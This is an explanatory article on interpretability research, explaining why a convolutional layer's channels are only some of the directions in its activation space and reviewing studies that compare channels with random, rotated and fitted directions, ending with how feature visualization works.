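# Channels as Directions in Activation Space: Why a Layer's Channels Do Not Exhaust Its Features

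## What a channel is, and what a direction is

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model, common in image recognition, that passes an image through a sequence of layers. Each layer applies a set of small filters at every position of its input, and the values that one filter produces at all positions form one *channel* of the layer. Training sets the filters' weights, so nobody chooses what each channel responds to. After training, one channel may have high values wherever the image contains a curve, and another wherever it contains fur.

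Interpretability researchers try to work out what goes on inside such models, and they have often studied them one channel at a time. A popular tool is *feature visualization*, in which an optimization procedure alters an image until a chosen channel responds strongly to it. The resulting image is a clue to what the channel detects. A set of these images covering every channel looks like an inventory of everything the layer has learned.

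A list of a layer's channels may not be a complete list of its features. Each channel is a single direction in a space that contains infinitely many, and the network can compute with combinations of channels that such a list leaves out. Researchers have disputed how much this matters in practice since 2013, first for image classifiers and later for language models, and the dispute rests on a small amount of linear algebra.

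### The activation vector

A layer's output for one image is a three-dimensional array of numbers. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) shows it as a cube, with two axes for the position in the image and the third for the channel. Each cell holds one activation, the strength of one filter's response at one position. *Feature Visualization* (2017) writes layer[x,y,z] for the cell at position (x,y) in channel z, and layer[:,:,z] for the whole channel. Strictly, a *neuron* is a single cell, but many papers use "neuron" or "unit" for the whole channel, since one filter produces all of its values.

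The values of all the channels at one position form a list, h = (h₁, h₂, …, h_c) for a layer with c channels, called the *activation vector* at that position. The layer's *activation space* is the space of all possible activation vectors, and it has one axis per channel. For example, each pixel of a colour image has a red, a green and a blue value, so its activation vector is its colour.

InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet), the image classifier used in much of the research on channels, produces hundreds of activation vectors per layer for a single image, one for each overlapping patch. To survey its layers, *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) uses a million photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and keeps one vector from a random position in each. Such a vector has perhaps 512 entries, one per channel. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020)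 followed the same procedure in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, and explained that vectors from the centre would over-represent whatever tends to be in the middle of a photograph. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) instead averages the vectors over all positions in each image. The average also has one number per channel, so the same algebra applies, but it loses the information about where things were in the image.

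### From axes to directions

The value of a channel is an inner product. Let e_k be the vector with a 1 in place k and zeros elsewhere, which points along the k-th axis. Then h · e_k = h_k, the value of channel k. This looks like a needlessly elaborate way to pick a number from a list, but it shows that the channel value is one case of a more general operation. Any other vector v of length 1 can take the place of e_k:

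h · v = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + v_c h_c

The result is positive when the angle between h and v is less than 90 degrees, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when the angle is greater. Such a v is a *direction* in activation space. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a direction as a linear combination of the neurons in a layer, which is equivalent once the length of v is fixed. The length is a convention, since doubling v doubles every reading but doesn't change how the images rank. A channel is the special case in which v lies along an axis. The axes together make up the *channel basis*, usually called the "neuron basis" in work on language models. The optimization that produces a picture of a channel also accepts any v in place of an axis, and *Visualizing Weights* uses it this way.

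For example, a yellow pixel has the value (1,1,0), equal parts red and green and no blue, so yellow lies halfway between the red and green axes. An image file can therefore represent yellow without having a yellow channel.

Directions off the axes matter because the next layer reads along such directions. In InceptionV1, as Olah and colleagues describe it, each neuron computes a linear combination of neurons in the previous layer and then applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For a filter that covers a single position (a 1×1 convolution), the linear part is w · h + b, where w is the filter's list of weights and b is a constant. The filter therefore reads the earlier layer along w. A 5×5 filter covers 25 positions, has a separate weight vector for each, and adds up the 25 readings.

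Some directions in InceptionV1 correspond to named classes. The layer mixed5b comes just before the class scores, and each score depends linearly on the layer's activations. The weights for the score of "fireboat", one of the ImageNet classes, therefore define a direction in mixed5b's activation space. Training could have aligned that direction with a single channel by making one weight large and the rest zero, but the arithmetic doesn't require this.

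More generally, linear reading does not favour the axes over other directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the argument for word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in a language model. If we multiply every embedding h by an invertible matrix M and replace the weight matrix A that follows with AM⁻¹, the model computes exactly what it did before, because (AM⁻¹)(Mh) = Ah, although every coordinate now means something else. The step from a convolutional layer's activations to the next layer's weighted sums has the same symmetry. If anything sets the axes apart, it is the ReLU, because it acts on each channel separately.

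### Spanning a space and listing its features

The channel values at one position completely determine h, and h determines the reading along every direction. The channel values taken together therefore contain any information that a combination of channels carries. But someone who inspects the channels one at a time may miss some of what the layer represents, because seeing each channel separately is not the same as having their values together.

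Suppose a layer has two channels, each with the value 1 for half of all images and 0 for the rest. In one network, the channels switch on and off together, so h is always (1,1) or (0,0). In another, they alternate, so h is always (1,0) or (0,1). Separate tallies of each channel's values are identical for the two networks because they don't record which values occur together. But the projection of h onto (1,1)/√2 is either 0 or 1.41 in the first network and always 0.71 in the second. Any later filter with those weights would therefore carry information about the image in the first network but not in the second.

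*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* compares channels to the letters of the alphabet. Twenty-six letters are enough to spell every English word, yet a person who knows only the letters has little idea of what the language can express. In *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared the neurons in one layer of AlexNet, an older image classifier, with the layer's principal components, which are perpendicular directions chosen so that each captures as much of the remaining variance as possible. Both bases span the whole space, but 42 principal components account for 80% of the variance, while reaching the same share with neurons takes the 2,782 with the highest variance. The layer's activity is therefore concentrated in a small set of combinations that a list of neurons does not show. These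 42 components are not necessarily 42 features, though, because variance measures only how much the activations change, and features do not have to be perpendicular.

A layer need not have infinitely many features, even though a space of two or more dimensions contains infinitely many directions. Activations can be read along any direction, whether or not it corresponds to anything the network represents. Elhage and colleagues give the example of cat and car, which are features, while cat+car and cat−car look like mixtures of features. Suppose that every activation vector is a sum x_cat w_cat + x_car w_car, where w_cat and w_car are fixed directions and x_cat and x_car are the strengths of the two concepts in the image. Those two strengths then determine the whole vector, and readings along the directions between w_cat and w_car only blend them.

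We can also count features by looking at the next layer. If it has 256 filters of size 1×1, it takes the dot product of the activations at each position with only 256 vectors. The number of features that matter to the network is therefore finite, but it may still be larger than the number of channels, which is called *superposition*.

### Three concepts in three channels

A layer with three channels is enough to show most of what can go wrong. Suppose that, at strength 1, a cat in the image produces the activation vector (1,1,0)/√2, a car produces (1,0,1)/√2, and a tree produces (0,1,1)/√2. When several are present, their vectors add. Each vector has length 1, and the angle between any two is 60°. Each is its concept's *writing direction*, the direction in which the concept moves the activation vector when it appears.

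Channel 1 responds to cats and cars, channel 2 to cats and trees, and channel 3 to cars and trees, so no channel is specific to one concept. The layer still separates the three concepts completely. For example, the vector (1,1,−1)/√2 has an inner product of (1 + 1 + 0)/2 = 1 with the cat vector, (1 + 0 − 1)/2 = 0 with the car vector, and (0 + 1 − 1)/2 = 0 with the tree vector. A filter in the next layer with these weights would respond to cats but not to cars or trees.

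| Vector that takes the reading | Cat | Car | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1: (1,0,0) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Channel 2: (0,1,0) | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Channel 3: (0,0,1) | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Writing direction of cat: (1,1,0)/√2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reading vector for cat: (1,1,−1)/√2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The *reading vector* for cat is not the writing direction of cat. The angle between them is about 35°. (The reading vector also has a length of about 1.22; scaled down to length 1 it gives 0.82 for a cat and still 0 for the others.) Reading along the writing direction, which seems the obvious thing to do, gives 1 for a cat but also 0.5 for a car or a tree, because the writing directions overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, split every linear reading into such parts. If w_i is the writing direction of feature i, f_i its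 strength and v_i the vector that reads it, then

v_i · h = (v_i · w_i) f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (v_i · w_j) f_j

with a further term for whatever in h the features do not explain. The first part is signal and the sum is cross-talk. A perfect reading vector has an inner product of 1 with its own writing direction and stands at right angles to all the others. One finds the three of them by putting the writing directions into a matrix as columns and inverting it; the rows of the inverse are (1,1,−1)/√2 for cat, (1,−1,1)/√2 for car and (−1,1,1)/√2 for tree. Only when the writing directions are all perpendicular does each one serve as its own reading vector. With four concepts in three channels no set of linear readings could separate all of them.

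A researcher studying how the layer represents cats by looking for the channels they activate would leave out channel 3 and its negative weight, because cats don't activate that channel. Without it, the reading is (1,1,0)/√2 again, which responds at half strength to cars and trees. Channel 3 matters to the cat reading because it is active for every input that could be mistaken for a cat based on channels 1 and 2 alone.

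If one patch contains both a cat of strength 2 and a car of strength 3, the activation vector is (5,2,3)/√2, or about (3.5, 1.4, 2.1). All three channels fire, including the two that respond to trees. The three reading vectors return exactly 2 for cat, 3 for car and 0 for tree.

What a channel appears to detect also depends on which images we show it. If we remove all the trees from the dataset, channel 2 responds only to cats. No test on those images can then distinguish it from a channel that detects only cats, even though the network's weights have not changed.

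The distinction between writing and reading also matters for interventions. Adding the writing direction of cat makes the layer's state more cat-like. Adding the reading vector instead would raise the strength of cat by 1.5 and lower car and tree by 0.5 each. A feature visualization of a direction v searches for an image that makes h · v large, so it treats v as a reading vector. If v were the writing direction of cat, putting some car and some tree in the image would also increase h · v.

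The vector h can be written as a sum of the cat, car and tree vectors or as a sum of the three axis vectors, so the algebra does not settle whether the layer represents "cat", "car" and "tree" or "cat or car", "cat or tree" and "car or tree". There are two reasons to prefer the first description. First, a patch with only a cat in it needs one nonzero number in terms of the concepts and two in terms of the channels, so the concept description is sparser if most patches contain one thing. Second, if filters in later layers have weights near (1,1,−1)/√2, the network itself uses the cat component separately from the other two. Neither reason can be found by examining the channels one at a time.

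### Feature, polysemantic, privileged basis

Researchers use the word *feature* in several senses, and some disagreements about channels are disagreements about the word. In parts of *Feature Visualization*, a feature is whatever a neuron or channel responds to, so a list of channels is a complete list of features by definition. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions and are not fully satisfied with any of them. The first is any function of the input, but this would admit mixtures such as cat+car. The second is a property that humans understand, but a network that predicts how proteins fold might rely on a chemical structure that nobody has yet recognized. They lean towards the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They admit that this is slightly circular, but it allows that a smaller network could represent the same property without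 devoting a neuron to it. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in their review of the field, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, instead define a feature as an irreducible unit of the network's representation, meaning one that does not break down into simpler independent factors.

For asking whether channels exhaust a layer's features, the useful definition of a feature is a property of the input that the layer represents and that later layers can use, whether or not a single channel carries it. Later layers need not actually use the property. In the three-channel layer, a cat reading is available, but whether the network uses it depends on the weights that follow. Shi and colleagues accordingly grade claims about features on a six-level scale. A claim near the bottom is that some decoder can recover the feature from the activations. A higher-level claim is that changing the feature changes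 the network's behaviour through the hypothesised pathway, which takes an intervention to establish.

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) defines a channel as *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated features. All three channels in the example are polysemantic. The term is loose because "feature" is loose, so someone who counted "cat or car" as a single feature would not call channel 1 polysemantic.

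A layer can have polysemantic channels even when it has enough dimensions for its features. Shi and colleagues take two features that lie on the two axes of a plane and rotate them by 45°. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the features remain perpendicular, and reversing the rotation recovers them fully. But activations taken directly from a ReLU are never negative, so if two concepts each activate the same channel when they appear alone, their vectors have a positive inner product and cannot be perpendicular. The 60° angles in the example illustrate this.

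A *privileged basis* is one whose axes the architecture or training treats differently from other directions. Word embeddings lack one, by the argument with M and M⁻¹, and researchers who study them construct directions such as the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman". Elhage and colleagues say the neurons of convolutional networks have a privileged basis because of the activation function, and they use the word "neuron" only in such cases. They think a privileged basis encourages features to line up with the axes but doesn't guarantee it. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the architecture fixes the axes and training determines the feature directions. Whether the two coincide in a given network has to be measured.

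## Channels compared with random, rotated and fitted directions

To see what is lost without channels, and so whether they are special, researchers have replaced them with random directions, a rotation of the whole channel basis, and weighted combinations of channels fitted to labelled concepts. The results seem to conflict, mostly because the experiments measured different things.

### Random directions judged by eye

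In the early 2010s, a common way to interpret a unit was to find the images in a set that activated it most and look for something they had in common. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) pointed out that this practice assumes the axes are especially good directions to inspect. They tested the assumption by ranking images by h · v for a random vector v, instead of by h · e_i, the value of unit i.

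Their first network classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and they searched held-out test images. The top images for one unit were 0s, 5s and 6s, which share a round stroke at the bottom. The top images for one random direction were all 2s with a loop at the lower left. They repeated the comparison with AlexNet and photographs from ImageNet, and the top images for each unit and each random direction again seemed to belong together. They concluded that the meaning lies in the activation space as a whole and that individual units are no more meaningful than other directions. If that were right, an equally long list of random directions would serve just as well as a list of channels.

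The evidence for this conclusion is thin. Szegedy and colleagues judged the rows by eye, gave no score, and printed only a few rows of each kind. They didn't report how many directions failed to produce a coherent row, so the comparison cannot show that random directions succeed as often as units do. They also acknowledged that looking at the top images doesn't explain how the layer behaves on the rest.

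A deeper problem with top images is that they can look alike even if the direction has no particular connection to what they show. A trained network tends to give similar images similar activation vectors, so the vectors for dog photographs may form one cluster and those for ships another. Along most directions, one cluster will reach farther out than the rest, and the top ten images will all come from it. If that cluster is dogs, cars might still rank above most of the dogs, but someone who looks only at the top ten would not notice.

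Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tested whether people find patterns along arbitrary directions, using text instead of images. BERT is a language model whose final layer represents a sentence as a vector of 768 numbers. They computed these vectors for 624,712 sentences from four sources: questions from Quora, two sets of text from Wikipedia, and novels. Annotators then looked at sets of ten sentences, which were either the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten picked at random. The annotators knew which source the sentences came from but not whether they were top-ranked or picked at random.

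Two annotators judged each set of sentences. Both found a pattern in the top-ranked sentences for 20 of the 25 neurons (80%) and 27 of the 33 random directions (82%), but in only 4 of the 29 sets of random sentences (14%). Top-ranked sentences therefore shared a pattern far more often than random sentences did, but no more often for neurons than for random directions.

The patterns also depended on the source of the sentences. Neuron 221's top sentences from Quora asked about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with dates, and those from the novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who had only the Quora sentences might have concluded that the neuron detects song titles. On average, a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources.

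Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of this to clustering. They checked whether the top ten sentences were about as close to one another as each was to its nearest neighbours in the whole dataset. The match was better for directions in which annotators had found a pattern (0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1) than for the others (0.010). Both scores are low, so clustering may be only part of the explanation. The annotators' readiness to see patterns probably contributed too, since one reported 40 patterns in 25 directions.

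The neurons still carried some information about words over their whole activation range, even though their top sentences were a poor guide to that information. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the Quora sentences into five bands by a neuron's activation. For 27.8% of neuron-word pairs, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the bands, compared with about 1.7% expected by chance.

The test covered one layer of one language model, and image classifiers may behave differently. But it removes the main support for the 2013 conclusion, because we would expect coherent top examples along many directions in any space where similar inputs cluster. For the same reason, a coherent set of top images doesn't show that a channel detects what those images have in common. A fairer comparison has to score each direction on a whole dataset, including the images that should not activate it.

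### Rotating the channels of AlexNet

Bau, Zhou and colleagues devised such a score in *Network Dissection* (2017). It requires images in which every object, part and texture is labelled, so they merged several labelled collections into a dataset called Broden. Broden covers 1,197 visual concepts, including scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels. For example, a black pixel on a cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

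The method treats each channel as if its only job were to mark the pixels that belong to some concept. For channel k, it goes through these steps:

1. Collect the channel's values at every position in every image, and find the threshold T_k that only the top 0.5% of them exceed.
2. Enlarge the channel's map of values to the size of the labelled image, and mark the region where they reach T_k. This region is the mask M_k(x).
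3. Compare the mask with the region L_c(x) that the labels assign to concept c, and compute the *intersection over union* (IoU) across the dataset:

IoU(k,c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

The bars denote the number of pixels, and the sums run over the images that have labels of the relevant category. The score is 1 if the channel marks exactly the concept's pixels and 0 if it marks none of them. Bau and colleagues call a channel a detector for c if the score exceeds 0.04. If a channel exceeds this threshold for several concepts, they keep only the one with the highest score. The number of *unique detectors* in a layer is the number of different concepts that have a detector, so ten channels that all detect dogs count as one.

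A cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. If the mask and the concept each cover 1,000 pixels, they pass when they share about 77. Some channels counted as detectors therefore miss most examples of their concept and often respond to other things. Bau and colleagues say that a different cut-off changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared. They also asked people to check the channel labels of an AlexNet trained to recognize places. In the last convolutional layer, conv5, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels for interpretable channels, compared with 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because Broden has few words for simple visual patterns.

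This score made it possible to test the claim of Szegedy and colleagues directly. If most directions in activation space correspond to concepts, replacing the channels with another set of perpendicular directions should yield about as many unique detectors, though perhaps for different concepts. If training has instead aligned concepts with the channels, the number should fall.

Conv5 has 256 channels. Bau and colleagues chose a rotation Q of the 256-dimensional space uniformly at random and replaced each activation vector h with Qh. Each coordinate of Qh measures h along a random direction, and the 256 directions are at right angles to each other. They then thresholded and scored these coordinates as they had the channels. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%.

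They also tried partial rotations, written Q^α with α between 0 and 1. At α = 0 nothing moves, at α = 1 the full rotation is applied, and values in between apply part of it. In a plane, for instance, if Q turns vectors by 90°, Q^0.5 turns them by 45°. The number of unique detectors fell as α grew and the directions moved farther from the original axes.

The rotation destroys no information, because later weights can compensate for it, as they could for the matrix M applied to word embeddings. Replacing a filter's weights w with Qw preserves its output, since (Qw) · (Qh) = w · h. For example, if h = (1,0) and w = (2,1), then w · h = 2. A 45° rotation turns h into (0.71, 0.71) and w into (0.71, 2.12), whose inner product is also 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. Bau and colleagues make the same point about the rest of the network. If g maps the layer's activations to class scores, then g(Qᵀr) gives the same scores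 from the rotated activations r, since Qᵀ reverses Q. The rotated layer therefore distinguishes images exactly as well as the original, although far fewer of its coordinates match a concept.

In a follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) tested whether a network can learn to use the rotated activations. They froze the lower layers of an AlexNet with 50.3% accuracy and retrained its upper layers from scratch. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the ordinary activations and to 51.7% with rotated ones. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on places and one on ImageNet. The number of unique detectors dropped in both, but it dropped more in the network trained on places, which had more to begin with.

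One example shows how visual inspection could have misled researchers in 2013. After a rotation, Zhou and colleagues looked for the random direction that best matched the concept "head". Its top image patches looked highly consistent, much like those of a channel that detects heads, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the channel's.

Broden could bias the comparison, since a direction that matches a concept missing from its 1,197 labels isn't counted. Directions can be tested without Broden's labels by removing one and seeing what the network can no longer do. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, switched off single channels in networks trained on ImageNet and on places. Switching off a conv5 channel that responds to beds lowered AlexNet's overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but its accuracy on youth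 hostels fell by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. For more than half of the conv5 channels, switching off that channel alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10%.

A random direction can be removed by rotating the layer at random, setting one rotated coordinate to zero, and rotating back. In both AlexNet and the newer ResNet18, this did less damage to the worst-affected class than removing a channel did. Channels are therefore special in how the network uses them as well as in how well they match human labels. Across all classes, however, the difference in damage was small.

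### Why the ReLU favours the axes

The layers after conv5 can read along any direction equally well, so they do not make training favor the axes. The preference for the axes probably comes from how conv5 computes its values. It first computes a vector z of weighted sums, one per channel, and then applies the ReLU to each sum.

If a layer with two channels has z = (1,−1), the ReLU gives (1,0), and rotating that by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating z first gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. The order matters because the ReLU sets the negative second entry of z to zero, but after the rotation no entry is negative.

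No matrix applied after the ReLU can reproduce, for all inputs, the effect of a rotation applied before it. For example, the ReLU turns both z = (1,−1) and z = (1,−3) into (1,0), so any matrix applied afterwards gives the same result for both. Rotating them by 45° before the ReLU instead gives (1.41, 0) and (2.83, 0), and no matrix can produce these two different outputs from the same (1,0).

The rotation in Network Dissection, by contrast, comes after the ReLU. The rotated version of AlexNet is as accurate as the original, but training could not have produced it just by learning different weights in conv5, because it requires an extra linear step after the ReLU. In this sense, the ReLU gives the layer a privileged basis.

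Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out exactly which changes of basis an activation function permits. They looked for every invertible matrix A for which some other matrix B satisfies

ReLU(Az) = B ReLU(z) for every z.

For the ReLU, these are the matrices that reorder the channels and multiply each by a positive number. Doubling z, for example, doubles the output. If a layer has no activation function, every invertible matrix is permitted and the axes have no special status. *Relative Representations* (2024) reports that the permitted matrices for GELU and the sigmoid, two other common activation functions, also only reorder and rescale channels.

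Experiments show that it matters in practice whether a rotation comes before or after a ReLU. In a small image classifier, Godfrey and colleagues transformed the weighted sums before a ReLU, froze the network up to that layer, and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs. A random rotation reduced accuracy much more than a random reordering and rescaling did. When Zhou and colleagues rotated AlexNet's activations after the ReLU, retraining brought accuracy to within 0.2 percentage points of the unrotated network.

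If the channels are special because of the ReLU, removing it should remove their advantage over random directions. Godfrey and colleagues repeated Bau and colleagues' rotation test on three networks trained on ImageNet. In a standard ResNet-50, which applies a ReLU to the output of each block, rotation reduced the number of interpretable units, as it had in AlexNet. In a version they trained without that ReLU, the number stayed constant. In a ConvNeXt, a newer design that also lacks an activation function at that point, the number increased.

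This supports the explanation, but the two networks without the ReLU had far fewer concept detectors in any basis, so a rotation had fewer to destroy. The modified ResNet-50 is better evidence than the ConvNeXt, which differs from the standard network in other ways too. BERT's final-layer vectors likewise don't come directly out of an activation function, which may help explain why its neurons did no better than random directions in Bolukbasi and colleagues' experiment.

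Even in networks with ReLUs, such as the two described here, how well features align with the channels depends on the training method. Zhou and colleagues added batch normalization, which rescales each channel's values during training, to AlexNet. The number of unique detectors fell greatly, while accuracy stayed about the same. They suspect that batch normalization lets the network rotate its axes more easily as it learns. In the ablation study, Zhou, Sun and colleagues added dropout to conv5, which switched off a random half of its channels at each training step. This left far fewer interpretable units and spread the information about each class over more channels.

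Godfrey and colleagues also connected the lower layers of one trained network to the upper layers of another that had the same design but had started from different random weights. If both networks had learned the same features and given each feature its own channel, reordering and rescaling the channels in between would be enough. Doing so lost less than 10 percentage points of accuracy at all but one of the layers they tried. An unrestricted linear map, which can also mix channels, lost almost nothing. Much of what the networks have in common therefore lines up channel by channel, but some of it can be matched only by mixing channels.

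### Directions fitted to concepts

The rotation test shows that channels beat random directions, but it doesn't establish that channels are the right directions to look at, because random directions are a weak baseline. In 256 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given one. The angle is within about 7° of a right angle 95% of the time, and even the closest of 256 randomly rotated axes is typically about 80° away. Suppose every feature in conv5 had a direction 30° from the nearest channel. The channels would still do far better than the rotated axes, but directions chosen to match the features would do better still.

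Bau and colleagues set out to measure how well single channels match single concepts, and they noted that earlier studies had often found concepts spread over several channels. To find out whether chosen directions match concepts better than single channels do, researchers have to choose such directions and test them.

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) used the same Broden labels to learn, for each concept, a set of weights that combined all the filters (channels) in a layer. They compared this combination with the single filter that matched the concept best. They worked mainly with an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and set two tasks. In segmentation, the combination had to mark the concept's pixels and was scored by IoU. In classification, it had to tell whether the concept was present anywhere in the image. They had pixel labels for 682 concepts and image labels for 1,189.

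The classification method averages each channel over all positions, takes a weighted sum of the averages using the learned weights, and adds a constant. A positive total indicates that the concept is present. Apart from the averaging, this measures activations along one direction in activation space. The segmentation method first replaces each activation with 1 if it exceeds the channel's top-0.5% threshold and with 0 otherwise, then takes a weighted sum. Its weights therefore combine on/off signals and do not define a direction in the space of the original activations.

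Fong and Vedaldi used one part of the data to choose the best single filter for each concept and to learn the weights for a combination of filters, then compared the two on another part. The table gives the share of concepts for which the learned combination did at least as well as the best single filter.

| Layer | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| conv2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
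| conv3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| conv4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| conv5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

These percentages include ties. They also understate what combinations can do, since a single filter is itself a combination in which all the other weights are zero. When a learned combination does worse than a single filter, the fitting procedure has usually failed to find good weights. Most failures involved concepts with few training examples, where the weights overfit the sample, or objects that covered less than 1% of the image. In conv5, for instance, 103 of the 133 concepts for which classification failed had at most 20 positive training examples.

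The size of the improvement is more informative than how often combined filters beat single ones. It was large for some concepts, and reached fourfold even for colours, which one might expect a single filter to capture. Combining filters improved performance by a factor of two to four across several networks trained with labels, and by a factor of five or six in networks trained without human labels, for example by predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. Fong and Vedaldi infer that networks trained without labels spread the Broden concepts over more filters.

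Net2Vec also measured how many of conv5's filters a concept needs, by refitting with only the filters that had the largest weights. In segmentation, performance peaked at 8 filters for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. In classification, scenes came close to their best performance with about 15 filters, and most other categories levelled off by 50. A typical object is therefore spread over more than one channel, but not evenly over the whole layer. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) still used Network Dissection and a 16-filter version of Net2Vec as baselines.

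Some filters also match several concepts. In conv1, about 15% of the filters were the best match for at least 20 concepts in segmentation, while in most layers a substantial share of filters was never the best match for any. One conv5 filter responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, though this could reasonably be called a single feature, "torso of a farm animal", without a Broden label.

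Single filters do worst on ordinary examples. For many images that contained a dog or a train, the best filter for that concept never crossed its threshold, so it marked nothing. Network Dissection's IoU pools pixels over the whole dataset, so it doesn't show how often this happens. When Fong and Vedaldi picked examples from the whole range of non-zero scores, the learned combinations marked sensible regions even for most of the low-scoring images, while the best filters did so only near the top of the range. A channel's top images therefore make it look like a more reliable representation of the concept than it is.

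In conv5, for 82% of the concepts, the filters that matched a concept well on their own also tended to have larger positive weights in the fitted combination. This fits both sets of results. Single channels carry some information about a concept, which is why they beat random directions, and combining several channels works better than using the best one alone.

Net2Vec had two advantages over a list of channels, because it was given the concept to look for and could adjust many weights to find it. Testing on separate images guards against weights that only fit the training examples, but it doesn't show that the network itself uses the fitted combination, since a classifier can pick up information that later layers don't use. Net2Vec's result shows that a decoder can recover the concept, which is near the bottom of the scale of claims that Shi and colleagues propose.

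Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) used a related method in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They collected examples of a concept, such as striped textures, and a set of random images, then trained a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the *concept activation vector*. They then calculated whether a small step along this vector would raise the network's score for a class, such as zebra, and reported the share of that class's images for which it would. This share therefore depends on how later layers respond to the direction.

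The classifier produces a vector even if the "concept" is a random set of images. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random images, and reject a concept unless its effect on the class is consistent across the runs. Their vectors span every position in the layer as well as every channel, so a vector can depend on where in the image something appears. This method and Net2Vec can find only concepts for which someone has supplied examples. Later methods avoid this restriction by finding directions without labels.

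The results of Szegedy and colleagues in 2013 and Bau and colleagues in 2017 are compatible. The first study showed that, for some random directions, the images that activate them most look alike, while the second counted how many directions match a labelled concept over a whole dataset. *Feature Visualization* reports experience broadly consistent with both, in that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than channels do. It gives no rates, and the random directions it illustrates were hand-picked for being interpretable, so its pictures cannot show how common such directions are. It also shows that combining channels can give a sensible result. For example, adding a channel for black-and-white images to one for mosaics produces a picture of a black-and-white mosaic. But it offers no general method for choosing such combinations, and leaves open whether some directions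 are especially meaningful.

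## A channel that responds to cats, foxes and cars

Unlike Net2Vec and concept activation vectors, feature visualization needs no labelled examples. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert applied it to InceptionV1 in *Feature Visualization* and published a picture of every channel in nine layers. One channel they singled out, unit 55 of layer mixed4e, responds to cats, foxes and cars. This mixture made them doubt that single channels are the right units for describing a network, and by 2019 they and their collaborators had tried several ways of picturing combinations of channels instead.

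### From noise to an image

Training adjusts a network's weights to fit a set of images. Feature visualization holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image. If I is the image and h_xy(I) is the activation vector at position (x,y), then visualizing channel k means looking for the image that maximizes

Σ_xy h_xy(I) · e_k

and visualizing a direction v means looking for the image that maximizes

Σ_xy h_xy(I) · v

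Only the target vector changes. Lucent's *Native Objectives*, part of the documentation for a software library that makes such pictures, averages over positions instead of summing, which merely rescales the objective. The search goes through these steps:

1. Fill the image with random noise and run it through the network up to the chosen layer.
2. Compute the gradient of the objective, which tells us how much the objective would rise if each colour value of each pixel rose slightly.
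3. Change all the pixels a little in the direction of the gradient.
4. Repeat. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert took 2,560 steps for most of their pictures.

The gradient for v is the sum of the gradients for the individual channels, each multiplied by that channel's entry in v, so a picture of any direction is no harder to compute than a picture of a single channel. Blending the channels' finished pictures would not produce the same image, because the image changes at every step and the channels' gradients change with it.

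Lucid, the code library for reproducing these pictures, usually reads a layer just before its ReLU. After the ReLU, an inactive channel has a gradient of zero, so a search that starts from noise could get stuck. Reading the values before the ReLU avoids this but changes what a picture of a direction means. Lucid's example of a random direction in mixed4d draws 528 random weights, one per channel, about half of them negative. The search can raise the objective by pushing the channels with negative weights far below zero, even though the ReLU would set those values to zero before they reached the next layer.

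Following the gradient without any constraint fills the image with fine, meaningless patterns that activate the channel strongly but don't occur in photographs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert don't fully understand why these patterns form, but they trace part of the problem to layers that skip or pool positions, which produce checkerboard patterns in the gradient. Researchers suppress the patterns by *regularization*, which means restricting the search to more natural images. They do this in three main ways.

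Frequency penalties lower the score of an image whose neighbouring pixels differ, or blur the image a little at each step. They remove noise but also discourage real edges. Random transformations shift, rotate and resize the image before each step, so that the search doesn't favour patterns that work only at one exact position. Most pictures in *Feature Visualization* used shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and size changes of up to 5%. A learned prior is a second model, trained on photographs, that confines the search to images resembling them. It gives the most realistic pictures, but it can be unclear which details come from the network under study and which from the prior.

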